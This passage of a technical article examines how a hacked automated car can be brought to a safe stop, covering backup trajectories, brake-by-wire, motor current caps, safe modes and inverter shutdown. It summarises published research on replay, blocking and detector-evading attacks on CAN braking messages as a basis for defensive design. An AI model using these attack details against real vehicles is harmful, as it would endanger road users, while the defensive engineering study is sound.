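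A stored path avoids this problem because the backup can steer along the bend. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes systems that can revert at any time to the last safe trajectory they computed. But the path reflects the traffic at the moment the car stored it. Suppose the motorway car stored its path 2 seconds before the stop begins. It travels 61 metres in those 2 seconds and another 117 while braking, so it needs 178 metres from the point where it stored the path. Suppose also that a vehicle 55 metres ahead, travelling at the same 110 km/h, brakes at 8 metres per second squared just after the car stores the path. That vehicle stops only 113 metres from the same point, and the car runs into it because it can't detect it.

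After an ordinary fault, the car can use its newest path. At 110 km/h, with an update every 0.25 seconds, it travels less than 8 metres between updates. After an intrusion, the newest path is the least trustworthy, because the intruder may have written it. If the detector takes 5 seconds to raise an alarm, the car needs a path at least 5 seconds old. A path covering 10 seconds of driving at 110 km/h is 306 metres long. After 5 seconds, 153 metres of it remain, which is enough to stop. Once the path is more than about 6 seconds old, too little remains, so an intruder who stays hidden longer than that leaves the car with no trusted path it can use.

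The hydraulic design has a similar weakness. An intruder who controls its planner could leave the valve set to brake at 1 metre per second squared, which would lengthen the reference car's stop to 467 metres. A mechanical minimum of 3 metres per second squared would limit the distance to 156 metres, but the planner could then no longer choose a gentler stop.

A backup with its own sensors can respond to traffic that has moved since the car stored the path. Ackermann (2023), in *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, evaluated such a system for the German research project UNICARagil. The normal planner prepares emergency paths in advance. If the car's normal sensing or planning fails, Safe Halt follows the stored path, checks it for obstacles with independent sensors and adjusts the speed. It could therefore brake harder for the stopped vehicle in the example above.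 Ackermann concluded that the system met its requirements and recommended validating it on public roads.

Safe Halt is only partly independent of an intruder. Someone who controlled the normal planner could supply a path that ended in a tunnel, and a sensor that only detects obstacles would not reject it. Safe Halt also relies on the car's ordinary motion control and actuators, so it can't help if the intruder has reached the brakes.

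Waymo's design is closer to a second driving system. Waymo (2017) reported backups for steering, braking, power and computing, and sensors with overlapping fields of view. It said that a secondary computer always runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the primary system has failed. Waymo presents these backups as protection against technology failures. How much they would help against an intruder depends on whether the two computers have different software and who can update them.

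### Why two identical units share one weakness

Fu and colleagues point to the Boeing 777, whose flight controls use three redundant channels and a voter. If one channel fails, the other two outvote it. But if all three run the same program and one attack takes over all of them, they can send the same false command, and the voter will pass it on.

Imrell and colleagues point out that fault-tolerance methods assume engineers know the possible failures and can set bounds on them. These methods do not model an attacker who deliberately causes several failures at once. Similarly, Tsai and colleagues note that extra sensors help against random attacks but not against an attacker who knows and targets a particular sensor. For example, the same beam of light could make two cameras of the same model fail.

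*Synergistic Simplex* recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor because copies share design faults. To protect against intruders, the less visible parts have to differ too. One attack could defeat two computers from different suppliers if they run the same operating system, use the same encryption software or accept updates signed with the same key.

### The cost and risk of another unit

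Fu and colleagues consider three full channels too expensive for cars. Their safety channel costs less because it uses simpler programs and fewer sensors, and only the safety controller has to meet their highest reliability requirement. They argue this from a comparison of designs and have no cost data. In a case study of a motorway-driving system, Piątek estimates that analysing safety and security together could also reduce development effort by up to 66.5 per cent. That figure covers engineering work but not the extra parts in every car.

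An intruder can also attack the new unit, which is a bigger problem than cost. The stop channel is a valuable target because it can overrule everything else. In Fu and colleagues' design, an intruder who took over the safety controller could switch off the main computer and steer the car. Their model included faults in the safety controller, but it assumed that a faulty controller stops sending commands, whereas an intruder would keep it sending them.

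If the channel can only brake and hold the lane, an intruder who takes it over can stop the car but can't steer it into a wall. Stopping the car in live traffic could still kill someone, but a full second driving system would give the intruder far more control. A car could have a capable second computer for ordinary faults and a small, isolated channel that can overrule both computers but can only brake and hold the lane.

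Isolation also makes the channel harder to repair. If it has no radio link and accepts no remote updates, someone has to visit each car to fix a flaw. Repairs in the Jeep recall took many months. A fleet operator whose cars return to a garage every night could probably fix them all in days, so an isolated stop channel is more practical for driverless taxis than for privately owned cars.

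## Stopping by braking

Once the stop channel has control, it has to slow the wheels. Friction brakes are the car's strongest means of doing this, but an intruder can hurt people by disabling them or by applying them at the wrong moment.

### Stopping distance

Until the brakes take effect, the car travels a distance equal to its speed *v* times the delay *t*. It then loses speed at a steady rate *a*, so it needs v ÷ a seconds to stop. Its average speed in that time is half of *v*, which gives a braking distance of v² ÷ (2 × a). The total is:

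d = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

With no delay, the reference car stops in 117 metres and 7.6 seconds when braking at 4 metres per second squared, the usual limit for a planned stop. At 8 metres per second squared, near the maximum for tyres on a dry road, it stops in 58 metres and 3.8 seconds.

A heavier car needs more braking force to slow at the same rate, though mass doesn't appear in the formula. Slowing a 2,000 kg car at 8 metres per second squared takes 16,000 newtons (16 kN).

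Any new car approved under UN rules should manage a stop somewhere between these two. According to a comparison listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the basic dry-road test starts at 100 km/h and allows a stopping distance of 0.1v + 0.0060v² metres, with *v* in km/h. That is 70 metres, including a delay of about a third of a second. The same formula gives 84 metres from 110 km/h.

### When braking harder is riskier

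Suppose a driver is following the motorway car at the same speed, 1 second behind, a gap of 31 metres. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The car behind travels 46 metres before braking and 58 metres while braking, or 104 metres in all. The gap accounts for 31 of those metres, so the motorway car has to take at least 74 metres to stop to avoid being hit.

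If the motorway car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the follower hits it after 3.3 seconds, while travelling 43 km/h faster. If the motorway car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the follower stops 43 metres behind it, and even a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react would avoid a collision. In this example, the follower avoids a collision if the motorway car brakes at less than about 6.3 metres per second squared.

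Gentle braking is the wrong choice if something is blocking the road. With a stationary lorry 80 metres ahead, the motorway car would stop 22 metres short if it braked at 8 metres per second squared, but would hit the lorry at 62 km/h if it braked at 4.

A hacked car, unlike a broken-down one, also has a reason to brake hard because the intruder may disable the brakes at any moment. Braking for two seconds at 8 metres per second squared slows the reference car to 52 km/h and removes 77 per cent of its kinetic energy, while braking at 4 for the same time leaves it at 81 km/h with more than half its energy. Whether braking hard is worth the risk of being hit from behind depends on how close the following vehicle is, so even a simple stop channel would benefit from a rear-facing sensor.

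The following driver's reaction time depends partly on the car's lights. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), the UN braking rules for passenger cars, requires the stop lamps to come on when automatic braking slows the car by more than 1.3 metres per second squared. Manufacturers may add a special emergency signal, but normally only from 6 metres per second squared, so a planned stop at 4 metres per second squared shows only the ordinary stop lamps and the hazard lights. An intruder who switched those lights off would make even a gentle stop dangerous.

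### What presses the pads

In brake-by-wire, an electrical signal sets the braking force. Hydraulic brake-by-wire still uses fluid. A control unit runs an electric motor, which pushes a piston to pressurise the brake lines. The motorway car has no pedal to push the fluid if the electronics fail, so it needs a second pressure source, typically a pump in the unit that also handles anti-lock control.

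In electromechanical brakes, a small electric motor at each wheel squeezes the pads against the disc through gears or a screw, without any fluid. According to All About Industries, they respond in 80 to 100 milliseconds, compared with about 150 for electrohydraulic brakes. At 110 km/h, the faster response shortens the stopping distance by about 2 metres.

The table shows a typical arrangement, though manufacturers divide the work in different ways.

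| Equipment | Control unit | Supply | What is left if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hydraulic pressure source | Main brake unit | First low-voltage supply | The second pressure source |
| Second pressure source | Anti-lock and stability unit | Second low-voltage supply | The main source, perhaps without full anti-lock control |
| Electromechanical brakes | One unit per wheel, plus a central unit that shares out the force | Two low-voltage supplies, each for two wheels | Two braked wheels if one supply fails |
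| Electric parking brake | Its own unit or one of the brake units | Low-voltage supply | The main brakes, but possibly nothing to hold the parked car |
| Regenerative braking | Inverter | High-voltage battery, plus low voltage for the electronics | The friction brakes |

If the brakes depend entirely on stored energy, UNECE requires at least two completely independent reserves. Each must have its own connection to the brakes but needs to act on only two wheels. The stopping distance depends on which two wheels brake, because braking shifts weight onto the front. From 110 km/h, a car could stop in about 100 metres with the front pair, 119 with one front wheel and the diagonally opposite rear wheel, and 138 with the rear pair, compared with 59 with all four. These distances are calculated by assuming that the tyres can transmit a force of 0.8 times the weight on them, that the weight is evenly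 divided among the wheels when the car is standing still, and that the height of its centre of gravity is one fifth of the wheelbase.

These are best cases. When only one front wheel and the opposite rear wheel brake, the front wheel brakes harder and pulls the car towards its side, so the steering has to correct for it.

The electric parking brake is a limited backup. It usually clamps only the rear wheels, and its motors are slow because they normally work on a stationary car. If it slowed the reference car at 2 metres per second squared, the stop would take 233 metres and 15 seconds. The UN rules require the parking-brake control to work while the car is moving, but allow it to do so by applying the main brakes. In a car designed that way, an intruder who disabled the main brakes would also disable this use of the parking brake.

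Regenerative braking uses the drive motor as a generator and returns energy to the battery. A complete stop from 110 km/h releases only about 0.26 kilowatt-hours, but braking at 4 metres per second squared from that speed initially produces 244 kW. If the battery can accept 100 kW, regeneration initially slows the car at only 1.6 metres per second squared. A full or very cold battery accepts much less, and regenerative braking weakens as the car comes to a halt.

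Friction brakes must therefore be ready to take over. If regenerative braking that forms part of the main braking system suddenly cuts out, UNECE requires the friction brakes to make up at least 75 per cent of the lost force within a second. An attacker who controls the inverter could exploit that delay, but would gain much more by making the motor drive the car forwards.

### Brakes without fluid in production

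Bosch planned to launch its hydraulic brake-by-wire system from autumn 2025 and was developing an electromechanical version, according to AutoTechInsight's *Bosch gearing up to launch innovative brake-by-wire system later this year* (2025). Bosch expected more than 5.5 million vehicles worldwide to have brake-by-wire by 2030.

Electromechanical brakes followed quickly. In May 2026 Brembo announced that Sensify, a system with no hydraulics, was in series production for a large carmaker it would not name. Hurd (2026) noted in *The First Modern Car Without Hydraulic Brakes Is Headed to Production* that the company gave few details of what happens when something fails. China Daily reported that Sensify distributes control to the individual wheels. That could help against an intruder, unless all four wheel units share the same software or central command. The Chinese manufacturers Li Auto and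 Chery also planned cars with electromechanical brakes for 2026.

The rules had to change to allow such cars. The UN's vehicle forum adopted a new version of Regulation 13-H in November 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2024) says it is meant to cover brakes that use stored electrical energy both to carry the command and to produce the force. The Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) adds that the driver must control this energy, and that the car must display a warning from its energy-management system at the start of each use. China published a binding standard in May 2025 with minimum requirements for redundancy, reliability and testing, according to All About Industries' *Without Hydraulics Brake-by-Wire in Small Series by 2026*.

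Neither condition suits a car with no driver. A further proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2026), would adapt the regulation to automated driving. It sets requirements for the backup and parking brakes, lets a car disable its manual brake controls while it drives itself, and adds tests for cars without such controls. The forum was due to vote on it in June 2026.

The 2023 text of Regulation 13-H also assumes that the main braking system has no more than one failure at a time, which may not be true during an intrusion. Independent energy reserves do not help if one false command reaches both circuits.

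### Keeping the wheels turning

A wheel that locks under braking slides instead of rolling. If the front wheels lock, turning them no longer steers the car, and if the rear wheels lock first, the car can spin. Anti-lock control measures each wheel's speed and releases and reapplies the brake many times a second on any wheel that is about to lock.

Even without locking, tyres have to share their grip between slowing the car and turning it:

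Total grip² = braking² + sideways acceleration²

On the dry road assumed above, the tyres can produce a total acceleration of about 7.8 metres per second squared. Braking at 4 leaves 6.7 for steering, but braking at 7.5 leaves only about 2.3. On a wet road with half as much grip, a request to brake at 4 would use all the grip, and anti-lock control would have to reduce the braking force for the car to steer. The car would then need more than 117 metres to stop.

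In the UN braking tests, a car must achieve the required performance without locking its wheels above 15 km/h, leaving a 3.5-metre-wide lane or rotating more than 15 degrees. A stop channel that could apply the brakes but had no anti-lock control or steering might fail all three conditions.

Anti-lock control can also weaken working brakes, because it releases the pressure if false readings indicate that every wheel is about to lock. In a real collision, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the anti-lock system activated unsafely after a tyre failed. In July 2026 the United Kingdom proposed requiring manufacturers to analyse faults in any connected system that affects braking. A UN working party approved an amended version in September, and the final vote is due in March 2027. The fault analysis would also show which false readings an intruder might use. Wiring the wheel-speed sensors directly to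 the brake unit would keep their readings off the shared network.

### Preventing the car from braking

An intruder can prevent braking by blocking or falsifying the requests sent to the brake unit. Berdich and Groza (2023) simulated this in *Secure by Design Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Accordance with ISO 21434*. In their model, a driver-assistance unit sends deceleration requests to the brake unit over a CAN bus. Without an attack, the car stops about 2 metres short of a child who steps out from behind parked cars.

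Berdich and Groza first replaced some of the braking requests with old ones that asked for no braking. With a quarter replaced, the car still stopped, 19 centimetres from the child. With half replaced, it hit the child at 26 km/h, and with three quarters replaced, at 42 km/h. Blocking requests did less harm, causing a collision at 9 km/h when half were missing and at 32 km/h when 70 per cent were. Random values in the requests caused a collision every time, at 44 to 57 km/h. False distance readings also caused collisions, but false values for the car's own speed did not. In this system, the braking request therefore needs the most protection.

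The researchers also tested attacks that stay just below a detector's alarm threshold. At each step, the detector compares the request with a predicted value and updates a running sum:

New sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + difference − tolerance)

The detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. For braking, the researchers set both the tolerance and the threshold at 6 metres per second squared, because their predictions could be wrong by that much even without an attack. A false request could be 6 below the predicted value without adding to the sum, although full braking in the simulation was only about 10. All three hidden attacks on the braking request caused collisions, at 23 to 48 km/h. Better predictions would leave an intruder less room to falsify requests, so these results are stronger evidence about loose detectors than about detectors in general.

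Detection alone doesn't solve the problem. Berdich and Groza point out that the driver-assistance unit could notice that the car was not slowing as requested, but the brake unit still couldn't tell which request was genuine.

Authentication with a message counter helps. With a 4-bit counter, a replayed message has a 1 in 16 chance of being accepted, and random requests still caused a collision at 39 km/h. None of the attacks caused a collision with an 8-bit counter, which lowers the chance to 1 in 256. Berdich and Groza still consider 8 bits too few against an intruder who records the order of the messages, and recommend 32 or 64 bits. Counters that long would need a newer version of CAN that allows longer messages.

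Their risk ratings also show what changes when nobody can press a pedal. They calculate risk from the impact of an attack and how feasible it is:

Risk = 1 + impact × feasibility

They rate the impact of blocked braking requests as moderate (1), partly because a warned driver can still brake. With a highly feasible attack (2), the risk is 3 out of 5. In the motorway car, losing the brakes would surely be severe (2), raising the risk to the maximum of 5.

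### Forcing the car to brake

The brake unit can resolve conflicting requests by following the hardest one. An intruder in the driving computer then can't cancel a stop by requesting zero braking, but can slam on the brakes in front of a lorry. If the unit followed the gentlest request, the intruder could no longer force hard braking but could prevent it. No rule based only on the size of the request protects against both attacks.

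The braking rules for ordinary vehicles rely on a driver. UNECE requires that faults in the electronic controls "shall not apply the brakes contrary to the driver's intentions". *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) requires emergency braking systems on lorries and buses to avoid braking when a driver would see no danger, and to let the driver interrupt the braking, for instance by pressing the accelerator hard. A passenger in the motorway car can't interrupt the braking, and giving passengers a way to do so would give an intruder another input to fake.

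A limit on the braking force is more useful. The brake unit could accept any authenticated request up to 4 metres per second squared, but exceed that only if a separate distance sensor confirmed an obstacle. In the earlier example, the following vehicle could stop in time after a forced stop at 4, but not at 8. The drawback is that a blinded sensor could prevent harder braking in a real emergency. The stop channel might therefore need permission to brake hard without confirmation.

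The brake unit should also limit the difference in braking force between the left and right wheels. Stability control brakes single wheels to keep a car from spinning, and an intruder who could brake single wheels this way could turn the car without controlling the steering. The parking brake should not clamp the rear wheels fully at speed, whatever message it receives.

An intruder who reprograms the brake unit can remove all these limits. The car then needs either a second brake unit with different software or a way to stop without using the brakes.

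### Brakes against a motor at full power

An intruder may leave the brakes alone and command full power from the motor instead. Suppose the reference car's motor can deliver 300 kW. Force is power divided by speed, so at 110 km/h:

Motor force = 300,000 W ÷ 30.56 m/s ≈ 9.8 kN

The brakes produce 16 kN in the other direction, which leaves 6.2 kN to slow the car:

Deceleration = 6,200 N ÷ 2,000 kg ≈ 3.1 m/s²

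If the car kept slowing at that rate, it would stop in about 10 seconds, after travelling about 150 metres. That is more than two and a half times the usual distance, and the brakes would have to absorb about 2.4 MJ instead of 0.93 MJ. If they were already hot, they might weaken before the car stopped.

The stopping distance is probably longer than 150 metres, because at constant power the motor's force grows as the car slows. In theory, at 68 km/h it would equal the 16 kN braking force, and the car would slow no further. Real motors reach a torque limit first. If that limit corresponds to 12 kN at the wheels, the motor reaches it at 90 km/h. The car then slows at only 2 metres per second squared and takes about 217 metres in total to stop.

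Other simplifications make the result too pessimistic. The calculation leaves out air drag and rolling resistance, which both slow the car. It also caps the braking force at 16 kN, roughly the limit of the tyres' grip, although many brakes can produce more. On a driven wheel, the brake works directly against the motor, and only the difference between their forces has to pass through the tyre. If the brakes on the driven wheels had enough spare force to cancel the motor's, the car could still stop in about 58 metres.

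A gentle stop, at 4 metres per second squared, normally takes 8 kN of braking force. That is less than the motor's 9.8 kN, so the car would speed up at about 0.9 metres per second squared with its brakes on. The stop channel therefore has to measure how quickly the car is slowing and brake harder until the car slows as planned, or else cut the motor's torque.

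## Slowing the car by limiting motor current

The stop channel can weaken the motor by capping its current within the car, instead of overpowering it with the brakes. An intruder who commands full power then gets only a small part of it. Air drag and tyre resistance slow the car, which takes minutes instead of seconds.

### Why current sets torque

In an electric motor, current in fixed windings produces a magnetic field that pulls the rotor round. For a motor with permanent magnets, lecture notes from Aalto University give a relation equivalent to:

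T = 1.5 × p × ψ × i

Here *T* is the torque, *p* is the number of pairs of magnetic poles, ψ is the magnets' flux through the windings, and *i* is the part of the current that produces torque. The motor's construction fixes *p* and ψ, so the car controls torque by changing the current. Suppose the reference car's motor has 4 pole pairs and a flux of 0.1 webers. At 700 amperes it produces 420 newton-metres. With a 10-to-1 reduction gear and wheels with a radius of 0.35 metres, that gives a force of 12 kN at the road, the torque limit assumed earlier.

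At high speed, the spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the inverter's. According to EVKX's *Traction Inverters in Electric Vehicles*, the inverter then has to weaken the magnetic field, which uses some of its current. A given current cap therefore allows less torque at high speed than at low speed. The motor controller recalculates the current thousands of times a second, so a cap takes effect almost immediately.

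### Where the cap can sit

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2020) describes how a torque command passes through a typical electric car. A powertrain control unit combines requests from the accelerator pedal, cruise control and stability system into one command. The motor controller calculates the current needed and signals the gate driver, an amplifier that switches the inverter's transistors. A sensor measures the current so that the motor controller can correct it. In the motorway car, the driving computer's requests replace the pedal's.

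A power cap set in the driving computer won't stop an intruder who has taken over that computer. If the powertrain unit or the motor controller enforces a 10 kW cap instead, the intruder gets only 10 kW even when requesting 300. To get more, the intruder has to reprogram that unit or find a message that raises the cap. While the car is moving, the unit should therefore accept messages that lower the cap but reject any that raise it.

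Becker and colleagues put uncontrolled acceleration in the strictest safety class for car electronics. They want the powertrain unit to check torque requests from other systems, including false ones from "malicious intruders". But a false request can look reasonable, such as one for full power to join a motorway. A cap on motor current works without having to tell false requests from genuine ones, but it has to act quickly. Becker and colleagues note that some in the industry allow 200 milliseconds to reach a safe state after the powertrain unit loses control of its torque command. In that time the reference car travels 6 metres, and a motor at full power would add about 3 km/h.

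The inverter's hardware is harder to reach. It already has a current limit because too much current would overheat the motor or exceed what the semiconductors can carry, as a text from Purdue University explains. That limit is far too high to slow a car, so the stop channel would need a second, much lower limit that it could switch on through its own wire. *Vehicle Safe-Mode, Concept to Practice Limp-Mode in the Service of Cybersecurity* (Dagan, Montvelisky and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar feature in many control chips. A voltage on one physical pin overrides the chip's normal program and sets its outputs to fixed values. While the stop channel held that voltage, no message on the car's networks could undo the override.

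In general, the lower the cap sits in this chain, the fewer intruders can lift it. The battery's management unit is an exception. It can reduce the power it offers, but the motor controller has to apply the new limit, and an intruder in the motor controller can ignore it. The battery can then enforce the limit only by disconnecting itself, which cuts off the power completely.

### How the reference car slows

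A useful cap has to be very low, because a car needs little force to keep moving. The force that resists it is:

F = ½ × air density × drag area × v² + rolling resistance × weight

The drag area is the car's frontal area multiplied by a factor for its shape. With an air density of 1.2 kg/m³, a drag area of 0.6 m² and a rolling resistance of 0.01, the reference car meets 336 newtons of air drag at 110 km/h and 196 newtons of rolling resistance. With no motor torque, these 532 newtons slow it at only 0.27 metres per second squared. The drag also weakens as the car slows, so the coasting distance is:

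d = (m ÷ 2k) × ln(1 + k × v² ÷ R)

Here *m* is the car's mass, *k* is half the air density times the drag area (0.36 kg/m), and *R* is the rolling resistance in newtons. The car coasts about 2.8 km in about 3.6 minutes, roughly 24 times as far as it would travel braking at 4 metres per second squared.

Holding 110 km/h takes the same 532 newtons, or about 16 kW. By the simple torque relation, that requires 31 of the motor's 700 amperes. A cap above these levels doesn't slow the car. The table shows the speed the reference car eventually settles at under different caps on wheel power.

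| Power cap | Level road | 3% climb | 3% descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power | Stops after 2.8 km | Stops after 1.0 km | 119 km/h |
| 3 kW | 43 km/h | 14 km/h | 131 km/h |
| 10 kW | 88 km/h | 43 km/h | 151 km/h |
| 30 kW, a tenth of full power | 142 km/h | 101 km/h | 187 km/h |

On the descent, gravity pulls the car forwards with 589 newtons, more than the 532 newtons resisting it, so the car speeds up slowly even with no power.

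A cap on power works much less well than a cap on current at low speed, because the same power gives more force the slower the car is moving. A 10 kW cap still allows 3,600 newtons at 10 km/h, and an intruder could take a parked car to 30 km/h in about 8 seconds. A cap of 14 amperes never allows more than 240 newtons. With that force, the car could eventually reach about 40 km/h on a level road, but it would barely move off from a standstill and couldn't climb a 3 per cent slope.

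Limiting therefore takes away most of the intruder's power to accelerate, but it doesn't stop the car.

### Limp mode

Many cars already reduce their own power after a mechanical or electrical fault. This limp mode lets the driver "limp back home" without damaging the car further. According to Dagan and colleagues, a control unit that detects an overheating engine or a failing gearbox may cap the speed, hold the car in second gear, or shut the engine off and let the car slow to a stop. Restarting the car often ends limp mode after a temporary fault, but a serious fault may need repair at a garage.

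Some Hyundai and Genesis electric cars reduce their power in a similar way if the unit that charges the 12-volt battery fails. Hyundai designed them to keep full power at first, while they warn the driver. They then reduce it in three stages and lose all drive after 22 to 45 minutes. Steering, brakes and airbags keep working, according to Automotive Dive. Hyundai identified no related crashes or injuries and considered the warning period reasonably sufficient, but still recalled the cars in 2024. It warned owners by letter that losing all drive power increases the risk of a crash. The motorway car would need far less than 22 minutes to find a place to stop, but an intruder could do a great deal of harm in that time.

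### A safe mode for hacked cars

*Vehicle Safe-Mode, Limp-Mode in the Service of Cyber Security* (Dagan, Marchetti and colleagues, 2017) proposed using limp mode against intruders, and the 2020 paper tried the idea on the road. The 2017 design uses a safe-mode manager, a program or separate device that receives alarms from the intrusion detection system. The manager rates the threat, for example from 1 to 5, and looks up a response in a table based on that rating and the car's speed and movement. Switching off stability control, for instance, might be acceptable on a straight road at low speed but could cause a crash in a fast bend.

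In transparent mode, the manager sends messages that the control units already recognise as signs of a fault, such as a dangerously hot engine, and the units respond by entering limp mode. The control units need no new software, so the manager could be added to existing cars. However, the car can respond only in ways its manufacturer planned for faults. The engine's control unit may also keep reporting a normal temperature, so the car could switch in and out of limp mode. An intruder who can send the same false reports can also slow the car.

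Extended mode requires new software in selected control units so that they can respond to dedicated safe-mode messages, which can carry an authentication code. The responses can do more than reduce power. Besides restarting or isolating units, as in REACT, the car could ignore non-essential messages or move essential ones to an emergency line. It could also wait until an attack begins to authenticate critical messages, which saves network capacity the rest of the time.

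An intruder would try to end safe mode, so Dagan and colleagues make the way out depend on how serious the attack was. After a minor attack, the manager can restore normal driving by itself. In other cases the driver has to approve the change, and after a major attack only an authorised garage can make it. They also mention remote recovery as an intermediate step. The motorway car has no driver to approve the change, so after anything more than a minor attack it would have to wait for a technician or accept a remote command, which an intruder might imitate.

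The design assumes that the intruder can send false messages on the CAN bus but can't directly control the manager or interfere with its commands or the detector's alarms. It also assumes that at least one detector recognises the attack. Dagan and colleagues suggest protecting the alarms and commands with cryptography or a separate line. Even then, an intruder who had taken over the motor controller could make it ignore a genuine command to reduce power.

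### The road test

The researchers tried a simplified version on a 2015 Skoda Octavia, which has a combustion engine and an automatic gearbox. They pulled fuses and unplugged sensors but never found a message that triggered the car's limp mode, so they imitated it by sending the gearbox requests for lower gears. An add-on device would normally plug into the diagnostic port, but that port carried hardly any of the messages they needed, so they connected to the powertrain network elsewhere in the cabin.

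The manager intervened only above 40 km/h. In one drive, the Skoda was going 77 km/h in sixth gear when an experimenter triggered the alarm by hand. The manager warned the driver by voice and on the dashboard, and shifted down step by step towards first gear. The car slowed to 40 km/h in 25 seconds, an average deceleration of about 0.4 metres per second squared.

In another drive, at 70 km/h, the driver kept pressing the accelerator for 18 seconds. The gearbox tended to ignore requests for a lower gear while the pedal was down, so the manager put the car in neutral, which Dagan and colleagues describe as generally unsafe. Once the driver released the pedal, the manager shifted down again. Below 40 km/h it left the gearbox alone, and the driver could continue or look for a safe place to stop and restart the car.

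These drives show that an added device can reduce a real car's driving power while the driver still steers and brakes. They are much weaker evidence about a hacked car, because nobody attacked the manager and a human driver chose where to stop. The method also relied on a security weakness, since the gearbox accepted requests from a device imitating the gear selector. A car that authenticated those requests would have rejected the manager's as well as an intruder's, so the manufacturer of a well-protected car would have to build the manager in.

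### Slowing stolen cars

Police in North America have used gradual power reduction to stop car thieves since 2009. General Motors' OnStar service can slow a stolen car over the mobile network, and had helped stop thieves this way nearly 250 times by October 2013, according to Automotive Fleet's *Five Years Later, OnStar Slows Down Car Thieves* (2013).

The owner reports the theft to the police and then calls OnStar, which checks that the owner hasn't opted out of the slowdown feature and locates the car by GPS. Officers must have the car in sight before they request a slowdown. OnStar turns on the hazard lights so the officers can confirm it is the right car. Cars.com's *OnStar Stolen Vehicle Slowdown* (2009) explains that each car also has its own electronic code.

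OnStar sends the command once the police judge it safe. The engine control unit then reduces torque to match a requested speed, according to Operation CHARM's *Antitheft and Alarm Systems*, a repair manual. GM's *Stay ahead of vehicle theft this summer with simple steps and OnStar* (2026) describes the car as slowing to idle speed while keeping its brakes and steering. When Kelsey Mays of Cars.com tried the system, pumping the accelerator did nothing, but Mays could still steer and brake.

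In an early case in Visalia, California, a man with a shotgun took a Chevrolet Tahoe and sped away from the police. OnStar disabled the accelerator, and the man fell into a swimming pool as he fled on foot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OnStar stops truck that was carjacked at gunpoint* (2009). The police recovered the Tahoe less than 16 minutes after the first call to OnStar. Other cases went less smoothly. One thief jumped out of an SUV while it was still rolling, OnStar reports. In Louisiana, an armed man stayed in a slowed truck for hours before he surrendered.

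The published results are encouraging but limited. The figure of 250 includes only successes, and there is no count of failed attempts or of crashes during a slowdown. In 2013 OnStar was slowing only five to seven cars a month, about an eighth of the rate it had forecast in 2009 (600 a year). CJTEC's *Vehicle Stoppage and Pursuit Management for Law Enforcement Agencies*, an American guide for police, notes that few cars have such a service and that officers may struggle to contact the provider in time.

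When a thief drives a stolen car, the engine control unit still runs the manufacturer's program. In a hacked car, the intruder may control that unit, and there may be no police officer following to judge when it is safe to slow the car.

### When a cap helps

The main advantage of a cap is that a false alarm does little harm. If the motorway car applied a 10 kW cap and drove the 5 km to the next exit, its passengers would lose at most about 40 seconds. Since most alarms are probably false, the car could apply a cap in response to evidence too weak to justify a stop. Dagan and colleagues similarly argue that entering a safe mode unnecessarily is more acceptable than leaving an intruder with unlimited control.

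The car also keeps its steering, brakes and lights. Even with no motor power, it can coast for 2.8 km on a level road, far more than the 440 metres it needs to reach the shoulder. At 110 km/h, a motor capped at 10 kW pushes with only 0.33 kN, so it barely interferes with braking, even in a gentle stop.

But an intruder who controls the steering or brakes still controls them after the motor current is capped. After 30 seconds of coasting, the reference car is still travelling at 85 km/h with 60 per cent of its original kinetic energy, enough to kill someone if the intruder turns the wheel. Wasif and colleagues found that most proposals for responding to intrusions while driving are incomplete, for instance because they offer only a few predefined actions. A current cap used alone has the same limitation.

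A slow car on a motorway is also a hazard. At first the car slows so gently that a driver one second behind who didn't notice would take about 15 seconds to close the gap. The danger grows as the car loses speed, especially because coasting doesn't trigger the rule that requires stop lamps to light during automatic braking. Without power, the reference car spends its last 1.8 minutes below 40 km/h. Under a 3 kW cap, it could continue at 43 km/h for as long as the battery lasted. A driver approaching from behind at 110 km/h who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would need about 50 metres to avoid hitting it. In fog, or when a lorry ahead changes lanes at the last moment, the driver may not have that much room.

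A very low cap can also strand the car. If it stops on a 3 per cent climb with its current capped at 14 amperes, it can't move off again, even to clear a level crossing.

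## Cutting the power

A current cap still lets the motor push a little. Disconnecting the supply removes the push altogether, and no false message can send current through a circuit that is physically open. In an electric car, "cutting the power" can mean that the stop channel stops the inverter from switching, opens the contactors (the heavy relays that connect the high-voltage battery to the rest of the car), or removes the low-voltage supply to the electronics.

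| Cut | What stops working | How fast | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter stops switching | Controlled motor torque | Within about 50 milliseconds | Steering, friction brakes, lights and computers |
| Contactors open | Everything that runs on the high-voltage battery, including the low-voltage charger | A few hundredths of a second | The same, until the low-voltage battery runs down |
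| Low-voltage supply removed | Computers, sensors, steering, brake control and lights, and usually the motor too | Almost at once | Only parts that need no electricity |

None of these cuts stops the car, which rolls on until drag or the brakes stop it.

### Two ways to shut down an inverter

The inverter feeds the motor through six electronic switches, two for each of the motor's three cables. The inverter can shut the motor down by opening all six switches, or by closing the three on one side, which joins the cables together and shorts the windings. Either way, the motor stops driving the car, but the wheels keep turning the motor, and its permanent magnets still induce a voltage in the windings.

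Each switch has a diode beside it, which lets current through in one direction even when the switch is open. If the induced voltage is lower than the battery's, no current flows and the car simply coasts. If it is higher, current flows through the diodes into the battery. The motor then works as a generator and brakes the car, and nothing controls how hard. Ragazzo, Dilevrano and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Turn-off Safe Modes of Ferrite- and NdFeB- Interior PMSMs*, give a condition for avoiding this that is equivalent to:

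√3 × p × ψ × ω < battery voltage

As before, *p* is the number of pole pairs and ψ is the magnets' flux; ω is the motor's speed in radians per second. With the values assumed earlier, the reference car's motor turns at 873 radians per second (about 8,300 rpm) at 110 km/h and induces about 605 volts. If the battery supplies 400 volts, the car fails the condition at any speed above 73 km/h. In normal driving, the inverter avoids this problem by weakening the magnetic field at high speed, but it can't do so once it stops switching.

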